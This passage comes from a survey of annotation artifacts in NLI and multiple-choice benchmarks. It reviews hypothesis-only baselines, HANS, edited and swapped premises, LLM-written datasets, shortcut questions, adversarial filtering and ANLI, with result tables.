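| News | program matched similar sentences | 38.8% | 44.3% |
| Wikipedia | program matched similar sentences | 44.6% | 45.0% |
| Wikipedia | program matched translations | 32.4% | 40.5% |

The classifier did not beat the majority baseline on any of the matched datasets, as one would expect if the writing task caused the regularities. However, it also failed on the Wikipedia hypotheses that workers had written, even though "never", "not" and "any" were strongly associated with contradiction there. Each dataset had fewer than 7,000 training examples, and Vania and colleagues warn that the numbers may not be very informative.

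Their word counts are better evidence. Negations top the list for contradiction in both datasets that workers wrote, but none is among the top three words in any of the matched datasets. Word overlap, however, became a much stronger cue in the matched data. In the matched news pairs, the two sentences shared an average of 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22% or 23% otherwise, compared with 24% and 18% in the written news pairs. A program that looks for similar sentences finds many near-duplicates, and a near-duplicate usually follows from the original. The pairing method can therefore create an artifact even when nobody wrote the sentences for the task.

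### Language models as annotators

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Grace Proebsting and Adam Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to four language models and checked 300 labels from each. They agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama 2's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% in SNLI. They dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. Each remaining model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises, which gave 133,629 pairs for training and 6,525 for testing.

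They then trained BERT on the hypotheses from each source and tested it on all four:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

On data from the source it was trained on, the classifier scored 86% to 96% for the language models and 72% for people.

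The high scores partly reflect repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten well-chosen words exceeds 60% accuracy on each language model's data but barely beats the majority baseline on SNLI. SNLI's workers had access to advice against reusing the same sentence, whereas the language models handled each premise separately, so GPT-4 had no record of how often it had already used the phrase.

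Some of the cues come from the instructions, as Proebsting and Poliak (2024) observed in an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. "There", which opens the entailed sentence in the prompt's example, marks entailment 99% of the time in Mistral's data. "Someone", which is also in the prompt, occurs 4,092 times in Llama 2's hypotheses, always in neutral ones. "Sitting" and "couch", which mark Mistral's contradictions, appear in the prompt too. This supports the priming hypothesis better than anything in the human data, at least for language models, which are known to copy features of their prompts. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so a firmer test would change the example and see whether the words changed with it.

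The models' data resemble SNLI so closely that an SNLI-trained classifier works on them, and there are three possible explanations. One is that the task itself might lead any competent writer to the same solutions. A writer who needs a true statement about an unseen photograph can be vague, one who needs a possible statement can add a motive, and one who needs a false statement can put the people somewhere else.

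People and models used the same strategy to write contradictions, but people favoured the word "sleeping", GPT-4 "swimming" and Mistral "sitting". A defender of the natural-property view might say that people and models agree because the associations belong to English, but then the difference in words is hard to explain. Generic words such as "outdoors" and "activity" support the natural-property view better. They mark entailment for both people and GPT-4, and general statements are true of more scenes.

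The third explanation is that the models learned the regularities from people. They trained on human text, which may have included SNLI, so their output is not independent evidence of what the task or the language produces. Proebsting and Poliak found little sign of direct copying. On average, a model's hypothesis and the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label shared only about a fifth of their combined vocabulary, and a manual review of thousands of examples did not find simple paraphrases. But a model could pick up the general style of NLI examples without memorising any of them. To check for this, they tried models with public training data, but those models could not write accurate entailments.

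The task seems to be the best explanation for the shared strategies, since it also explains why the physicians used them. The experiment cannot measure how much imitation contributed.

### SEA-NLI's attempt to prevent artifacts

*SEA-NLI* tried to prevent these patterns through its instructions to GPT-5.2, which wrote premises and hypotheses about eight Southeast Asian countries. The model was not allowed to create a contradiction by simply adding "not", hedge a neutral hypothesis with "might", or change "dog" to "animal" to get an entailment. The three hypotheses for a premise could differ in length by at most four words. *SEA-NLI* then rejected any pair that either of two automatic classifiers labelled correctly, and regenerated it under stricter rules. Only 2% of the first batch of 23,712 passed. Native speakers reviewed the final 2,160 examples.

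The hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% do not establish that this worked. They apparently come from prompted chat models, since the full-pair scores listed beside them are essentially the ones these models achieved without training. A prompted model has not learned which words go with which label in this dataset, so it cannot exploit such a pattern even if one exists.

The comparison with a 33.3% chance level is also misleading, because the scores are weighted F1, not accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers for a label that are right) with recall (the share of that label's examples that the model finds), and the weighted version averages this over the labels. Suppose the labels are equally common and a model always answers "neutral", which is sensible when the premise is missing. It is right a third of the time, but its F1 is 0.5 for neutral and 0 for the other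 two labels, so its weighted F1 is about 17%. A model with a score in the twenties could therefore have accuracy at or above chance.

*SEA-NLI* also reports a result that points the other way. A rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment, the mid-length ones contradiction and the shortest neutral scores 54% on the harder part of the dataset and 39% on the rest. The paper attributes the higher score to a surplus of entailments in the harder part. That may be right, but the rule ignores the premise, and a classifier trained on the hypotheses could use length along with other cues.

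### Length and negation across datasets

Sentence length is the clearest case of a regularity that comes from the annotation procedure. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses are the longest and entailed ones tend to be short, but in *SEA-NLI* the order is reversed. In MedNLI, the median is five words for every label. In the translated pairs that Vania and colleagues collected, entailed hypotheses averaged 18.6 words, neutral ones 16.0 and contradictions 14.2. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues discouraged annotators from tying length to the label, and these annotators wrote hypotheses of almost equal length when they started from empty boxes. If English made neutral statements longer, the order would not change so easily from one dataset to the next.

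Negation is harder to attribute to either the task or the language. In 2020 and 2022, Md Mosharaf Hossain and colleagues examined how often it occurs in NLI datasets and other language benchmarks. According to *ScoNe* (2023), their work shows that negation is underrepresented and often has no effect on the label. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) adds that one can often delete the negation without changing the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues estimate that changing a negation would alter the label about 80% of the time, but they consider only negated examples that are already contradictions. Hossain and colleagues looked at negation more widely, so the findings need not conflict.

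Negation is scarce in NLI data, which is evidence against treating the data as a fair sample of English. It is scarcest in SNLI, probably because SNLI was built from photo captions, and people describing a photograph mostly mention what is in it. However, frequency alone cannot show whether negation is naturally linked to contradiction. Ordinary English has no NLI labels, so counting its negations does not show how many of them contradict an earlier sentence.

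How strongly negation predicts contradiction depends largely on the task. Negation is a strong predictor when annotators write from scratch, a much weaker one when they edit a premise, and no longer among the leading cues when a program pairs existing sentences. The word "not" means the same thing in all three cases, and it can determine the correct answer. To test this directly, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE data, added negation to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had annotators label the new pairs.

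## Whether models rely on the regularities when they see the whole input

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model could get most SNLI labels right without the premise. It cannot show that a model trained on both sentences does so, because the baseline is a separate model trained only on hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine training a person on examples that contain giveaway cues. The person has to use the cues if the context is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown everything.

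On the defect view, if a shortcut can earn a high score, the score is hard to interpret whichever model earns it. But we have to test a given model to find out whether it takes the shortcut. Tan and colleagues did this with shuffled premises, and Gardner and colleagues did it with single words. Both groups found that models trained on sentence pairs had learned to rely on cues in one of the sentences. Their inputs were unnatural, though. A fairer test uses sensible sentence pairs for which the shortcut and a correct reading give different answers.

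### HANS and its three heuristics

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test for three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MultiNLI. Under each rule, the model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats material from the premise.

| Heuristic | The hypothesis repeats | A pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI training pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that break it |
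|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | words of the premise, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Where the lexical overlap rule applies in the training data, it gives the right answer 89% of the time. Only about one in 1,500 training pairs breaks the rule, so a model that followed it would lose almost no accuracy on an in-distribution test. Half of the pairs that break it have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by keeping the rule and adding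 an exception for negation.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five that fit it and five that break it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every hypothesis would be plausible. A pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would have been too easy, because a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without comparing the sentences. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted a model's answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

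The four models tested on HANS were all trained on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes each sentence in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical parse, and BERT was first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on HANS.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
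|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" to nearly every example. BERT's overall accuracy on HANS works out to about 55%, close to what guessing would give, because it was near-perfect on the half where "entailment" is correct and very poor on the other half.

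BERT did not always apply the rules. It was right on about half of the pairs where the hypothesis asserts a clause that follows a word such as "if" or "unless" in the premise. But it was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, for example by changing "The senators mentioned the artist" to "The artist mentioned the senators".

Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI for workers from the same platform in an earlier study. They did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their errors, unlike the models', probably did not come from the three rules. These HANS figures exclude the more than half of the 200 participants who failed at least one of ten simple control questions. Three trained linguists averaged 97%.

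BERT seems able to tell subjects from objects, since it does well on grammatical tests that require this distinction. McCoy and colleagues attribute its failure on swapped sentences to the training data, which did little to make it use this ability. To test this, they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they withheld some of the templates, the results were mixed. In one case, the added data contained passive premises only in pairs that were not entailed, and BERT then got every entailed pair with a passive premise wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut that treated passive premises as a sign of non-entailment.

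These results show that models took a different shortcut from the one that hypothesis-only baselines measure. A model that looks for repeated words has to read the premise, but HANS shows that it can read it badly. HANS is also a problem for the defence that models rely on natural defaults. It is reasonable to assume by default that a sentence is true if it repeats the premise's words, but a competent reader drops that assumption when the word order rules it out, and BERT often did not.

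### Shortcuts that a partial-input baseline misses

Since word overlap involves both sentences, a dataset could pass every partial-input test and still be easy to solve with a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with altered versions of SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a full-input model can read the answer from the premise.

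A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they hid the label better in a second version. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair of code words gives the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
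| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. The code words therefore satisfy Gardner and colleagues' competency condition and the partial-input test, yet a model could get every answer right from the nine combinations of code words without understanding any English.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI by training BERT on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers often treat as the "hard", artifact-free part of SNLI.

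In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", and adding the word changed this to the correct answer, "contradiction". The most similar training examples had premises about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That judgement is debatable, since people do tend to smile when they face a camera, and Schwartz and Stanovsky might call this a sensible default. But a model that uses it is still guessing most of the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline would not reveal that.

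### Edited premises

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a full-input model would change its answer when the premise changed but a hypothesis that hinted at the original label stayed the same. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis.

They also used δ-SNLI, a dataset for a related task. Each example adds a third sentence to a premise and a neutral hypothesis, and the model decides whether the new sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. If the premise describes a man sitting in a dim restaurant, "He is browsing a menu" weakens the hypothesis that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 82% on this task with all three sentences and 65% with only the added sentence.

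They then picked test examples that a partial-input RoBERTa or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain artifacts. One researcher rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed, and another labelled the result without seeing the intended answer. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries the girl through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

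The final set has 600 examples, half from each dataset. A model that relied only on the unedited sentence would keep giving the old answer and get nearly all of them wrong. On the SNLI half, RoBERTa's accuracy depended on how the label had changed:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
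| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On the δ-SNLI half, the model scored 75% in one direction and 76% in the other. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the results as consistently above 70%, but the model scored only 42% on neutral hypotheses that became entailed. Even so, it usually followed the new premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full-input models might ignore the context, but doesn't prove that they do.

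The average over the six SNLI cells is 73%, well below the 91% on ordinary test pairs. Disputable labels could explain some of this gap, since the two researchers' agreement works out to about 85% of the SNLI pairs. The rest may come from the hypothesis's wording biasing the model, an effect that seems strongest for neutral hypotheses. The model got 90% of the former contradictions right, so it had no general difficulty recognising a new entailment. However, neutral hypotheses often mention purposes and states of mind, which a premise can rarely settle outright. The 42% could therefore reflect harder inferences as well as a learned link between such wording and the neutral label. It is also uncertain by about 14 points either way, because the cell has only 50 examples.

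A bag-of-words model that saw the whole input scored 16% on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other, below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the edits did not add simple word cues that RoBERTa could have used. The scores are so low partly because Srikanth and Rudinger chose many examples that the bag-of-words model had labelled correctly before the edit, so it was wrong whenever it repeated its old answer.

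This experiment comes close to testing the behaviour Schwartz and Stanovsky want from a model, where the hypothesis suggests a default answer and the premise overrides it. RoBERTa behaved this way in about three cases out of four.

Another way to look for reliance on cue words is to reword the telltale sentence and leave its meaning alone. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human paraphrases for 1,000 problems from δ-SNLI and similar datasets. Their measure of consistency, *P*<sub>C</sub>, is the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If *θ* is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

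$$P_C = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)],$$

where the average runs over problems. The term 𝔼[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] is the variance in correctness that comes from wording, and dividing it by the total variance gives wording's share. RoBERTa's accuracy on the δ-SNLI paraphrases was 84.6% and its consistency 90.1%, after reweighting to match the ordinary test set. The variance from wording is then (1 − 0.901)/2, or about 0.05, and the total is 0.846 × 0.154, or 0.13. Wording therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in whether the model was right. This is too much for a model that responds only to meaning, but it does not identify the cause. An unfamiliar phrase can mislead a model even if no word in it correlates with a label.

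### Unrelated premises

Hand editing limits the size of an experiment. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing and tested 15 models on ten datasets. They started with pairs that a model labeled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so a model that reads the premise should change its answer. They used five random premises for each pair and defined a model's attentiveness as the share of its answers that changed.

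The method assumes that random pairs are neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset and found that all of them were neutral in MultiNLI and RTE, but only 70% were in SNLI. Random captions often mention a man or a woman, and SNLI's annotators treated both sentences as descriptions of the same photograph, so a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts a person hiking with a big bag. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out for this reason.

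Models trained on RTE changed their answers at least 97% of the time, and so did models trained on SQuAD2.0, a question-answering dataset. Models trained on MultiNLI did so much less often:

| Model | Accuracy, smaller version | Accuracy, larger version | Attentiveness, smaller version | Attentiveness, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
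| DeBERTa | 90.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% | 89.3% | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 77.1% |

In all five families, the larger version had higher accuracy and lower attentiveness. A higher MultiNLI score therefore did not indicate that a model was using the premise more. The lowest attentiveness among the models fine-tuned on MultiNLI was 46.9%, for a sixth model, the smaller T5-1.1, whose accuracy was only 60.9%.

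Partial-input scores did not predict attentiveness well. When these scores were close to the majority baseline, full-input models were mostly attentive. When they were high, attentiveness depended on the dataset. On SQuAD2.0, a model found the answer 98.5% of the time after the researchers planted it in an unrelated passage, yet full-input models still detected when a passage did not fit the question. On MultiNLI, hypothesis-only scores were high and attentiveness was low. Elazar and colleagues therefore conclude that reliance on part of the input varies with the task and the data, a more mixed conclusion than Srikanth and Rudinger's.

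The differences between datasets may partly reflect their labels. RTE has no separate label for contradiction, so a model that labels unrelated sentences as contradictions passes the test on RTE and fails it on MultiNLI. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, so models trained on it learn to recognise when a question and a passage do not match. MultiNLI's annotators wrote every hypothesis in response to its premise, so the dataset contains few pairs of unrelated sentences. Models could therefore have low attentiveness on MultiNLI because they rely on the hypothesis, or because unrelated pairs were rare in their training data. Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the training data of the larger T5, and its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%, which is consistent with both explanations.

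A high score is limited evidence too, because random pairs share few words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever enough words overlap would pass this test but fail on HANS. The method also ignores every pair that the model originally labelled neutral, where Srikanth and Rudinger found their weakest result.

### Language models that need no task training

The models in these experiments are old by 2026 standards, and most learned the task from hundreds of thousands of annotated pairs. A modern language model can attempt NLI from instructions alone. Its pretraining text may have included SNLI or MultiNLI, but the model has had less direct training on what each dataset's annotators tended to write.

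Elazar and colleagues' results for GPT-3, a model from 2022, suggest that even a few examples can change how a model behaves. With instructions only, its accuracy on MultiNLI was 53.7% and its attentiveness 92.9%. With nine solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 77.4% and attentiveness fell to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 might have memorised the dataset, but that does not easily explain its low accuracy without examples. Nine examples are also too few to teach a model which words go with which label. The examples may instead have made GPT-3 less likely to answer "neutral", which would lower its attentiveness score even if it used the premise as much as before.

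A model can be both highly accurate and attentive. The largest Flan-T5 model, trained on instructions for more than 1,800 tasks, reached 89.5% accuracy and 98.9% attentiveness on MultiNLI without any examples in the prompt.

Newer language models can still pick up regularities from NLI data. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examines the tendency of entailed hypotheses to use more common verbs and other predicates than their premises. The models tested relied on this tendency and did worse on examples that went against it. Fine-tuning on NLI data made them rely on it more. The tendency has some basis in language, because a specific statement often entails a general one, and general words tend to be more common than specific ones. It is only a rough guide, since a hypothesis that uses common words can also be false.

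Someone who holds the natural-property view can point to the link between frequency and generality, but models' poor results on adverse examples support Gardner and colleagues' worry that models rely on such links too much. On the causal view, frequency should not matter in itself. Replacing a word with a rarer synonym leaves the correct label unchanged, so a model that changes its answer is using the wrong feature, even if that feature is usually a good stand-in for the right one.

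Another test, in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), gives models premises that carry no information and compares their accuracy on "easy" SNLI hypotheses, which a hypothesis-only classifier labels correctly, and "hard" ones, which it mislabels. A model that does not rely on regularities in the hypotheses should do equally badly on both. RoBERTa did 23.3 points better on the easy ones and scored below chance on the hard ones. Systems that turn the premise into a picture and answer questions about it stayed close to chance on the hard hypotheses. One of them still tended to answer "neutral" when a hypothesis mentioned something a picture cannot show, such as boys "trying to escape" a storm.

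RoBERTa's result agrees with the single-word experiment on SNLI. Like that experiment, it shows only which answer the model defaults to when the premise is useless. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited examples show that the same kind of model often gives a different answer when the premise is informative.

### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Success on partial input is a less reliable sign of a shortcut on multiple-choice tests, because a capable model may be able to work out the missing part. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options but not the questions from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 33 points.

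That largest gain came from Llama 2, which scored 58.5% on HellaSwag. Humans wrote HellaSwag's correct continuations and a language model generated the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer. This would be a familiar kind of annotation artifact. The researchers tested three other explanations.

One was memorisation, which they tested by giving models the question with four blank options, four copies of the correct answer, or no options at all. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well, and the models barely beat the majority baseline even in the best case.

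Another possibility was that some options look right on their own. The researchers had models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model accepted *k* options and the correct one was among them, it scored 1/*k*, the chance of picking the correct one at random from those it accepted. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when models saw all the options together, so the models must have gained something from comparing them. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison scored higher when judging options separately.

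The last possible explanation was that models infer the missing question. In a two-step version of the task, a model first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. This worked about as well as answering directly, and the invented questions were more useful than random ones in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers also examined 50 of Llama 2's correct answers on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. Llama 2 had therefore recovered the real question for about a third of the 50 correct answers, compared with none of 50 wrong answers.

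The 2024 models wrote little or no reasoning, so these experiments could show only that question inference was possible. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examines the written reasoning of 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance when they saw only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Writing out their reasoning significantly helped models in 25 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

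The researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC and sorted them by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, for example by choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question. Shallow cues were significantly more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

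These percentages apply only to cases where the model guessed a question, so they do not mean that 83% of all successes came from recovering the question. Written reasoning also may not describe how a model reached its answer. The researchers found that the reasoning agreed with the chosen answer and usually mentioned cues they had planted in the options. They call it "soft evidence", which seems right, because a model could pick an option for a shallow reason and then write a respectable justification for it.

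### How much shortcut questions change scores

If models can sometimes legitimately choose the right option without seeing the question, counting every question they answer this way will overstate how many are faulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a question has a shortcut only if strong models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what it was. This is decided by a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 also judges whether the guessed question matches the original, and in a validation test it agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

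On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut under the new definition.

The lower figure may make the benchmark look better than it is. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model may have "inferred" some questions by remembering them. The definition can also count legitimate success as a shortcut. A model that rules out three options because they are false is using knowledge the test is meant to measure, but its success still counts as a shortcut if it guesses the wrong question.

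Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the complete questions from 12 benchmarks and compared their scores on questions with and without shortcuts. If shortcuts inflated scores, models should have done better on the questions that had them. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on questions without them. On TruthfulQA the difference was larger, 60% against 78%. Super GPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, was the only benchmark where models did better on questions with shortcuts, 53% against 47%. Removing all the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

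This comparison cannot show how shortcuts affect models' performance on a given question, because the two groups of questions differ in other ways. A question that strong models cannot guess from its options may be oddly worded or have a doubtful answer, which would make it harder when they see the whole question. The stable ranking is more useful evidence, and suggests that these shortcuts do not give one leading model much advantage over another on these benchmarks, though all of their scores could still be somewhat too high.

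The defence that models infer the missing part is weaker for NLI than for science questions. The options of a science question share a subject, and the correct one is often a true statement, so a knowledgeable reader can work out the question without knowing anything about who wrote it. A hypothesis does not narrow down its premise in this way. A model might infer from "Nobody is singing" that the premise described a singer, but only by assuming that the annotator wanted to contradict it. Even a sophisticated guess about the premise therefore depends on the annotator's habits, unless world knowledge alone settles whether the hypothesis is true.

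## What happens when artifacts are filtered, balanced or trained away

In the paper that documented the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every SNLI contradiction that contains "no" would make the word predict the other two labels instead. They added that the examples a hypothesis-only classifier gets right include inferences worth learning, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead of eliminating them, because the individual examples are correct and the problem is their proportions.

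Balancing a dataset by deletion can remove nearly all the examples of a word. Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 contradictions with "nobody" in SNLI's training set and only 13 other examples with it. Reducing contradictions to a third of the examples with "nobody" would mean keeping only six or seven contradictions, which would leave a model about 20 examples from which to learn the word.

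### Filtering out easy examples

Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a model solves easily and keeps the rest, so researchers don't have to identify the artifacts in advance. AFLite, a 2020 version of the method, was designed to find and remove any artifact in crowd-written data. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend their objection about excessive balancing to such filters, arguing that a strong enough filter would leave no pattern to learn.

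Another method keeps "ambiguous" examples, where a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020, found that models trained on these examples generalise better than those trained on the full dataset. Gardner and colleagues took SNLI's ambiguous examples, balanced the labels, and applied their *z*-test for words that predict a label. The ambiguous set had far fewer such words than a random sample of the same size (about 24% of the training data). The weak correlations between common words and labels shrank, as did the more obvious ones.

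Better generalisation went together with fewer single-word correlations, which supports the defect view. It does not show that having fewer correlations caused the improvement, since ambiguous examples may also be more instructive in other ways. Gardner and colleagues themselves find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word.

Wu and colleagues made up for the discarded data by training the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI examples. They then rejected any example with a feature that was correlated with its label under the *z*-test. The features included single words, pairs of words, length, overlap with the premise and a hypothesis-only model's prediction. At first the filter rejected about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the artifacts too, so they trained it further to avoid those features before filtering its output.

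### Filtered benchmarks and fast gains

Schwartz and Stanovsky compared early and later scores on six benchmarks whose makers had used adversarial filtering or something similar:

| Benchmark | Task | Score at release | Later score, by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | choose what happens next | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | choose what happens next | 47% | 93% |
| ReCoRD | fill in a name missing from a statement about a news story | 47% | 94% |
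| DROP | answer questions that may need arithmetic | 47 F1 | 88 F1 |
| αNLI | choose the likelier explanation | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | choose which of two nouns fits a gap | 79% | 90% |

Most of these gains took a year or two. The scores fit Schwartz and Stanovsky's account of a race between filters and models, in which larger models find more elusive correlations. The same scores could also come from models becoming better at language, because a filter removes the examples that one model can solve, and a more competent successor should do well on the rest.

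Some shortcuts survived the filtering. Llama 2 succeeded on HellaSwag when given only the answer options, so a high score on the benchmark does not necessarily mean that a model used the context.

Results on SNLI suggest that the models also improved. Gururangan and colleagues' SNLI-Hard contains the test examples that fastText got wrong without the premise. The best model they tested in 2018 scored 86.5% on the full test set and 72.7% on SNLI-Hard. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reported 92.7% and 84.5% for RoBERTa. The gain was almost twice as large on SNLI-Hard as on the full test set, whereas a model that had only become better at guessing from the hypothesis should have gained mainly on the easy examples. RoBERTa was trained on two extra datasets, so the gain can't be attributed to its design alone.

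Models' reliance on word overlap changes in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis repeats the premise's words but does not follow from it. The smaller version of BERT got 12.9% of them right, and the larger version of RoBERTa got 56.2%. RoBERTa still used the shortcut often, but much less than BERT, and neither model's training data had been filtered.

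### Writing examples to fool a model

To build the dataset ANLI, Nie and colleagues had workers test each example against a model as they wrote it. A worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and saw how the model labelled the pair. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose a different label, at least two other people had to confirm the target label. The test sets contain only confirmed examples that the model had mislabelled, while the training sets also include examples it labelled correctly.

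After each round, they trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. The target model was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. Confirmed model errors fell from 18% of examples in the first round to 8–9% in the later rounds.

"Adversarial NLI" checks for artifacts by comparing RoBERTa models trained with and without the premises. "All data" in the table means ANLI together with SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

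| Input and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

The bottom row shows that the cues in SNLI and MultiNLI were useless on ANLI, as expected if workers could not fool the model with hypotheses that followed the usual habits. But a classifier also trained on ANLI beat chance by 9 to 16 points. People who write to fool a model evidently have habits of their own, so ANLI replaced the old artifacts with weaker new ones.

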